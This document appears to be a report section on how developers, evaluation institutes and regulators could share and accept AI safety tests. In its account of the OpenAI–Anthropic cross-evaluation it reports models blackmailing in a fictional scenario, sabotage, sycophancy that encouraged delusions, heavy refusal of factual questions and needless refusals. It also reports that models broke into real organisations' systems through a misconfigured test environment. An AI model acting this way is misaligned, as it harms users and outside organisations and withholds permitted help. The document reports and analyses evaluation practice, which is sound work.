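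Outsiders can't tell whether the forum's datasets overlap with other tests. DualChem, the benchmark from Scale AI and CAISSI, also covers dual-use questions, but in chemistry. A third group planning a dual-use biology benchmark now would find the forum's announcement but none of the items. In February, the forum said it would share more about these resources later in the year and planned to try exchanging information with other leading AI companies.

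### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Developers can also run their own tests on each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 and published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used public APIs, and each switched off some external filters that would have interfered with the other's tests.

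The table draws on OpenAI (2025) and on Anthropic's account, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues' *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025).

| Test | Run by | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more errors |
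| Deception and sabotage in 13 environments, 100 runs each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies |
| Harmful requests from simulated users | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than Claude models or o3 |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Blackmail in a fictional company | Anthropic | 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, in a modified version of the test |

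Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models. It also found that every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, in the worst cases encouraging a user's apparent delusions.

Many of the findings confirmed what the companies already suspected. OpenAI wrote that it had found similar strengths in its reasoning models internally, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. Some of the new information came from testing topics that OpenAI didn't usually prioritise, such as whether a model would report its employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without permission.

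The exercise also exposed faults in the tests themselves. OpenAI's automated grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini on resistance to jailbreaks. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. The grader tended to count a nuanced refusal as a failure, and it made this mistake more often on Claude's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues warned about graders like this, whose errors differ between models. A developer that tests only its own models could easily miss the problem.

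Anthropic's faults were in how it handled tools. It built its software around Claude, and in one large set of tests GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tool format in about 6% of conversations. Bowman and colleagues don't think these mistakes substantially changed their findings on misuse and sycophancy, but the mistakes made the more complicated tests harder to interpret. In a test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, probably mostly because they worked better with Anthropic's tools.

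A second method also changed one of Anthropic's comparisons. Its main automated tester, which started from 250 prewritten scenarios, found that o3 resisted misuse better than Claude Opus 4. A second tester, which chose its own lines of attack, found no advantage for o3 over the Claude 4 models. Anthropic ran both on the same models, so a different test of the same property was worth having here.

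The results could not affect the release of the tested models, because all of them were already public. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. The results could still help the companies improve later models.

Anthropic expects exercises like this to remain a small part of its testing. They take a lot of organising, and each side has to learn how to use unfamiliar models. Bowman and colleagues think that publishing test materials will often scale better, and Anthropic has released several of the tests it used, including the blackmail scenario. For example, if all six members of the Frontier Model Forum tested each other in pairs, they would need 15 agreements and 30 rounds of testing, whereas publishing their tests would take only six releases and let outsiders use them too. However, a developer that runs a rival's published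 test may miss things the rival's own staff would notice.

Developers also test competitors' products without any agreement. Mint's *Meta contractors posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini*, citing a WIRED investigation, reports that Meta's contractors tested three companies' chatbots on suicide, eating disorders and other sensitive subjects. In one round in August 2025, they sent more than 45,000 prompts and recorded the answers in spreadsheets. Meta called such testing standard practice in the industry. If so, several companies may hold unpublished results on the same rival products, and an outsider should raise their estimate of q, the probability that somebody has already run a planned test.

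Meta tested chatbots from OpenAI and Google, which belong to the same forum as Meta. But the forum's agreement mainly covers dangers such as weapons and advanced hacking, so Meta probably couldn't use it to share what it learned about teenagers' safety.

### Contamination and dangerous content

A developer that receives another company's test could train on its questions, deliberately or by accident. The usual solution is to share some questions and withhold the rest. Other teams can then see what the test covers, and the owner can use the withheld questions to check whether a model was trained on the shared ones.

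Suppose a company writes 400 questions, divides them at random and shares half. A rival's new model later gives safe answers to 95% of the shared questions and 80% of the held-out ones. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.95 × 0.05/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/200) = 0.032

The 15-point gap is almost five times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company should rely on the 80% figure and suspect that the rival trained on the shared half. With only 20 questions in each half, the standard error would be about 10 points and the same gap would be only weak evidence of such training, so small tests are hard to share safely in this way.

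Holding out some test items doesn't help when publishing even one question would be dangerous. The forum instead restricts who receives the material and what they may do with it. That can reduce duplication among its members, but everyone else has to build their own version. Academics also can't check whether the shared test is any good.

### Competition law

Competition authorities may treat some exchanges between rivals as collusion, especially exchanges about prices or future products. Safety results can include such information. A company that tells a rival its unreleased model solved 90% of a set of hacking tasks also reveals how capable its next product will be, and perhaps how soon it will come out. An agreement to delay releases until every developer's model had passed the same test could raise harder legal questions.

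The forum limits the agreement to three categories of information and a list of safety-related uses. It says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. Its public reports don't explain the legal reasoning, so other developers can't simply copy the arrangement. It is also unclear how far the law would restrict an exchange of ordinary evaluation results. Developers can avoid part of the problem by sharing results only after a model's release, or by publishing them, but then they can't learn from each other before the release.

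Fear of regulators can also discourage sharing. In its 2026 brief, the forum argues that companies will hold back if taking part exposes them to penalties or reporting duties, and it recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports. This would probably make developers more candid with each other. A closed exchange could reduce duplication among companies, but a regulator who can't see the results might commission the same test again.

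### Secrets on both sides

An outside evaluator often needs information that a developer wants to protect, and the reverse is also true. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. For the developer D and the evaluator E, let P be what each wants to keep private and R what each needs from the other. The problem exists when:

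P(D) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(D) ≠ ∅

In words, the developer has at least one secret that the evaluator needs, and the evaluator has at least one that the developer needs.

A developer may want to hide the model's weights, design and training data, and the version without safeguards. The evaluator may need the version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and may need to check the training data for the test questions. The evaluator wants to hide those questions, and sometimes the scoring method, because a developer that knows how an evaluator will score a model can train the model to score well. But the developer may need to see the failures to fix them.

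The usual way of testing a closed model protects the developer much better than the evaluator, because the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which was tested on the "semi-private" version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI because the test's owners wanted to keep the fully held-out questions off OpenAI's systems.

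Some conflicts between evaluators and developers are easy to resolve. For example, an evaluator needs to know that the model it tested is the one customers will get, but the developer may not want to describe what changed between versions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. Two evaluators could also compare identifiers to check whether they had tested the same model, which would help them avoid needless repeats.

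Protecting the questions is harder. Bucknall and colleagues explore cryptographic and hardware methods for doing this. One possible design would run the model and the test inside a protected part of a computer that neither party could inspect, and release only the scores. A company could then run its private refusal test on a rival's unreleased model without revealing the questions or seeing the model's weights. The results would be less useful for finding the cause of a failure, since nobody could read the answers. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements do too little for evaluators, so a planner shouldn't count on this option yet.

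### Depending on one supplier

Sharing reduces duplicated work, but it also lets one mistake affect everyone who shares. In the clearest example, four developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests run by Irregular, the security company that tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability.

On 30 July, Anthropic said that three Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during Irregular's exercises. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 4 August. A day later, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Hamit, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*,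 2026).

*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) publicly linked the three cases to a common supplier on 11 August. Google disclosed the fourth case in September. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular said that all four cases were one issue and that it had told the developers about it in late July. Someone who read the four disclosures separately could have counted four independent failures.

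Sharing a supplier changes how faults are spread across developers more than it changes the total harm to expect. Suppose each testing environment has a 5% chance of a serious fault. If four developers use four separate environments, there is a 19% chance that at least one is faulty, but less than one chance in 100,000 that all four are. If they share one environment, both chances are 5%. The average number of developers affected is the same either way.

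The shared environment can still be the better choice, because a specialist may make fewer mistakes than four companies working alone and can repair a fault for all its clients at once. Irregular said after Meta's disclosure that it was preparing a paper on how to run such tests safely, which could help other evaluators avoid the same error. But a developer that relies on a single supplier should inspect the environment for itself before the first run, including whether a model inside it can reach the internet, because a second supplier's test scores would not reveal an open connection.

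If four developers use the same faulty grader, all their attack success rates may be too low, and comparing the rates may not reveal the error. The same can happen when many teams use one implementation from a shared library. Repeating a small part of the test with independent software can reveal such errors. If a fault affects 5% of a test's items, and a second team using its own software would notice it on any of them, a random sample of 60 items has about a 95% chance of revealing it. For a shared test with 1,000 items, that is 6% of the work.

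## Dividing and accepting tests through institutes and regulators

Companies that share tests decide what to share and with whom, but public bodies can reduce duplication even when companies don't trust one another. An institute can test several developers' models with one method, or agree with institutes abroad on who will test what. A regulator can accept a test that a developer has already done for another authority.

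### One method for several developers

AISI runs its own tests on models from several companies, so it could tell that hacking ability had risen in models from more than one of them. CAISSI, its American counterpart, helped build DualChem. It had also published draft best practices for automated benchmarks by February 2026, when it was called CAISI, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it.

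A small team outside government can do some of this work. Emmerson and colleagues ran their 19 benchmarks on models from nine providers and grouped the results under four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Overall scores ranged from 17.9 out of 100 for Mistral to 73.5 for Anthropic. A regulator could use such a survey to decide which models to examine more closely, although the team doesn't offer it as a complete measure of risk or legal compliance.

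### The network's joint exercises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) includes institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK now coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

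The network has published three joint testing exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for a later one and found none.

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| Languages, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests and jailbreaks in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan each reran one language |
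| Agents, mid-2025 | Two unnamed models in each of two strands | Fraud and data leaks; hacking | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

The institutes ran all three exercises mainly to learn how to test together, and they didn't intend the results to be used to decide whether anyone should release a model.

### One model, three scores

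The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot that is the best public evidence of how far results can differ when several countries run the same test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same open model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points.

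The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted answers and the limit on how much the model could write. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, so most of the errors it first recorded came from its set-up. The American score was 96.4% and the British one 94.8%, a gap slightly larger than their two error margins combined. The UK appears to have used different worked examples, which may explain the remaining difference.

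On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent longer refining the instructions and got 82.7. If a regulator had required a score of 80, the model would have passed only with the US prompt.

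An authority that reuses a foreign score therefore needs the logs as well as the prompts and settings. The pilot also shows that replication can be useful even on a saturated benchmark. It revealed little about Llama's maths ability, but Singapore found a fault that could have affected its later tests.

### Where local testing still matters

The institutes in the language exercise divided the work in a way that saved a lot of computing and software. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform and sent the answers to institutes whose staff could read them. Another language model also graded every answer.

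The automated grades were much less reliable in some languages. They differed from human grades on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common problem was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. An institute that accepted Singapore's automated grades for Japanese because they were reliable in another language would have made a serious mistake.

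Law and culture can also change the right answer. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's team, which judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, noted that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The prompt could still be a fair test in another country.

The exercise on agents was harder to grade. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 fraud and data-leak tasks that the institutes ran in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one automated grader disagreed with people on 15–36% of the results and the other on 23–41%. People also disagreed with one another, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

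Native speakers found problems that were not visible in the pass rates. When an agent was given hidden instructions to act against a harmless user, both models scored better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team read the records and found that the models often failed to finish the harmful action in Farsi because they used their tools badly. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A regulator who had seen only the scores might have concluded that the models were safer in Farsi.

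Institutes can therefore share software and model runs more easily than grading. Repeating the human grading in each language costs more, but it provides information that another country's graders can't.

### Dividing one subject among institutes

The hacking part of the agent exercise shows a useful way to divide work. The UK, Australia and the EU ran two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, on the same two models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the EU's AI Office was one of the three. The institutes first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, to check that their set-ups matched. Each then varied different settings, such as the token limit, the tools or the randomness of the model's output. Staff from Kenya, Canada and Korea helped analyse the results.

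This arrangement repeated only the part that makes the other results comparable. It also let the institutes share software across borders. They used a version of Cybench that the American centre had written, although the US didn't take part in the exercise.

Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. But in AISI's later tests, stronger models solved some tasks only after the limit reached 50 million, so such findings can go out of date quickly. Institutes that divide up questions about method will have to revisit some of them as models improve.

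The work also exposed faults in the shared benchmark. The instructions for one Intercode task were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". This error directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another task on every attempt, probably because the test computer couldn't download a file. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some of those tasks were still solvable, so these percentages don't measure how many failures the faults caused. But because all three institutes used the same benchmark, their scores could have agreed closely and still been too low.

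Even the written findings need checking. The detailed analysis shows that Model E got worse as randomness increased and that Model F was largely unaffected, but the summary of key findings swaps the two models. An institute that took its settings from the summary would adjust the wrong model.

Dividing the work can also leave some members unable to check it. Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in all three exercises. They found that the institutes in charge also ran the models, and they found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and provided the scoring tools. Kenya and Canada may have preferred this division, and the published reports may leave out some of what they did. But if they cannot run the tests themselves, they have to trust the lead institute's results.

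### What an institute should pass on

The network has started to document the information others need in order to use a test result. It published NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide to best practice. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, covers reporting more broadly and recommends that evaluators state the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest.

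ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score is 74% to 89%, so a score of 87% from another institute on similar questions wouldn't contradict the first result. Without the interval, someone might commission an unnecessary third test to resolve the difference.

The guidance also separates what evaluators can tell the public from what they can tell a trusted institute or the developer. An institute could send a working jailbreak to another member of the network without publishing it. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, this would keep governments informed. But ISED's advice covers only what evaluators should report and doesn't specify when an authority must accept their findings.

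### Where the law may require a test twice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them. Emmerson and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify which tests provide good evidence. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more detailed and generally calls for outside evaluators as well as internal tests.

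The Code lets a developer rely on a similar older model instead of getting a separate outside evaluation of a new one, if certain conditions are met. The older model must normally have been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the developer must know its design, abilities and safeguards well. The new model must score no higher than the old one on suitable lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must have no reason to expect greater danger or a materially different kind of risk.

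This rule is most useful for a smaller or cheaper version of a company's own model. A more capable successor will usually fail the benchmark condition. The rule can prevent few repeats between companies, because a company will rarely know enough about a rival's closed model to rely on it.

American states are adding their own requirements. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California's approach includes a registry of auditors.

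These duties needn't lead to repeated tests. A developer can describe the same evaluation in documents for regulators in New York and Brussels, and an auditor can inspect the records of a test without running it again. Repeated tests become likely when authorities want results for different dates or model versions, or won't accept each other's auditors.

Suppose a developer commissions a hacking evaluation for the EU in October 2027 and updates the model in January 2028. An Illinois auditor could order a full new evaluation, or check the October logs and rerun a sample of tasks on the updated model. The sample would be enough if its results matched October's and the update hadn't added new abilities. Under the proportionality principle, a regulator would find it hard to call the full evaluation necessary if the smaller check was just as informative.

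California's registry could make it easier to find a qualified auditor, especially if other states recognised it. If each state kept its own list with different entry rules, a firm working in several states would have to prove its competence in each one before testing there.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

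The pledges and the accord are voluntary. They don't oblige a regulator to accept an evaluator's or auditor's findings in place of its own tests, and a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty under the accord.

Embedded evaluators could still prevent a good deal of duplication, because they could see tests that a company doesn't publish. An organisation with staff at both OpenAI and xAI, for example, could compare the companies' private refusal tests, which might show whether the tests are near-copies. Both companies would have to allow this, and an evaluator who could discuss each company's tests only with that company would save much less work.

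An outside audit has a wider scope than a model evaluation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to check a developer's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its models. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception. The methods for the top two levels don't exist yet.

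The usual worry is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. A company could hire three auditors separately and publish only the most favourable report, which would give the public worse evidence than a single audit. Suppose each audit catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and the auditors' errors are independent. A company with such a model would have a 20% chance of a clean report from one audit, but a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of at least one clean report from three.

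Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that prevent this kind of shopping. They also propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors, which could revoke accreditation. Requiring companies to register every audit before it starts would also help, because outsiders could see when a report was missing.

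Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption, such as the use of a particular model version and filter, no longer holds. This would make old results easier to reuse, because another authority could check the stated conditions instead of guessing whether the results were still valid.

### What chemical regulators do

Chemical regulators have a much stronger system for accepting each other's tests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the Mutual Acceptance of Data system in 1981. It requires member countries to accept a safety study from another member if the laboratory followed agreed rules. Without such a system, a company that wanted to sell a pesticide in ten countries might have to repeat the same animal studies for each. Several countries outside the OECD have also joined.

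OECD test guidelines describe how to carry out particular types of study, and the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how laboratories are run, including staff duties, equipment, records and sample storage. Government inspectors visit laboratories and audit studies, and inspectors from other countries periodically review how well each country's inspection programme works.

The company that needs the data normally pays for the study. Each government still decides what to do with the result, so two countries can accept the same study and reach different decisions about a pesticide. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its work on chemicals saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year, mostly by avoiding repeated tests. The OECD was assessing its own programme, but large savings are plausible because a single animal study can be very expensive.

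The EU's chemicals law, REACH, goes further by making companies share data. Before registering a substance, a company must ask the European Chemicals Agency whether anyone else has registered it. If a study on vertebrate animals already exists, the company must not repeat it. It asks the earlier registrant for the data, and the two must make every effort to agree on a fair price.

If two companies split the cost of a €300,000 study equally, each would pay €150,000, and if a third joined, each would pay €100,000. If the companies can't agree, the agency can let the newcomer use the study, so the owner can't keep competitors out indefinitely by withholding the data. The owner can still claim a share of the cost in a national court. After 12 years, other registrants can use the study summaries without paying.

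AI evaluation lacks most of what makes these systems work.

| Condition | Chemical safety | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed tests | Detailed guidelines for each type of study | General guidance, with different tests and harnesses |
| Checks on testers | Government inspections of laboratories | Proposals for accreditation |
| A stable subject | A substance keeps the same properties | Models, filters and tools change |
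| Open methods | A laboratory can know the test in advance | Developers can train on questions they have seen |
| A duty to accept or share | Binding rules | Mostly voluntary arrangements |
| A way to divide costs | A legal claim against later users | Private agreements |

Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. Institutes could agree on a form for recording a test, and developers could give every model version an identifier. Inspecting testers would take longer, but the institutes have already found each other's errors by reading code and logs. A cost-sharing rule would help most with expensive tests such as laboratory trials, whose findings a second company might want to use for a similar model.

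Test results are harder to share when the subject of the test changes from one company to the next. REACH can compel one company to use another's data because both sell the same substance. Two AI companies sell different models, so they can share the cost of building a test but still have to run it separately. Businesses that build products on the same model are closer to the chemical case. They could share a test of that model and pay only for tests of the tools and instructions they add.

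Two institutes could start by agreeing to accept each other's results on a few named benchmarks, for an exact model version, if the logs came with the scores. The receiving institute would rerun a small sample and could reject the result if the sample didn't match. This would require much less trust than a general promise to accept foreign evaluations.

### One central tester or several

A single international tester would produce the most comparable results. It could hire specialists whom ten small institutes would otherwise compete for, and developers would negotiate access only once. It could also keep dangerous test questions in one secure place. These are strong arguments in biology and hacking, where good testers are scarce and a leaked test could cause harm.

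But everyone would depend on that one body. When AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in 2026, governments could still turn to other testers. If AISI had been the only tester, those evaluations would have stopped for all of them. A central body could also cause delays. If it had staff for four full evaluations a month and developers submitted six models, it would have to delay two releases or test all six less thoroughly.

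Capture is another danger, because testers depend on developers' goodwill for early access to models and governments can pressure them. NIST wrote that the American centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is normal for a national agency, but it gives other countries a reason to keep some ability to check American results. Private auditors are less exposed to government pressure, although they depend on fees.

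Having several testers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose one central body would catch 80% of dangerous models, while three smaller bodies with less money would each catch 60%. If the smaller bodies' errors were independent, the three together would catch 94%. Now suppose they all use the same benchmark, which can't detect 15% of dangerous models. If each still catches 60% overall and their other errors are independent, the three together catch only 83%, barely more than the central body.

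Several testers would also raise more false alarms than one. If three testers each wrongly flag 10% of safe models, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag 27% of them. Regulators would need a rule for disagreements, such as having the testers exchange logs before anyone delays a release. The pilot suggests this can work, since the three institutes found why their maths scores differed once they compared code.

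A mixed arrangement could get most of the benefits of both. For each subject, one institute would lead and another would check part of its work, using different software and some different questions. If ten institutes each tested a model for all four risks in the EU's Code, they would run 40 evaluations. With one leader and one checker for each risk, they would run eight, and the four checks could be smaller than full evaluations.

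The institutes could rotate these roles so that the same few countries don't always lead. Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint exercise to have direct access to the models, lead some of the work and be free to publish separately. Equipping ten institutes to do this would cost more than relying on two or three, but it would be worth paying for at least those that act as checkers. A checker that has to use the leader's platform can't find the platform's faults, and one that needs the leader's permission to publish may not be able to report them.
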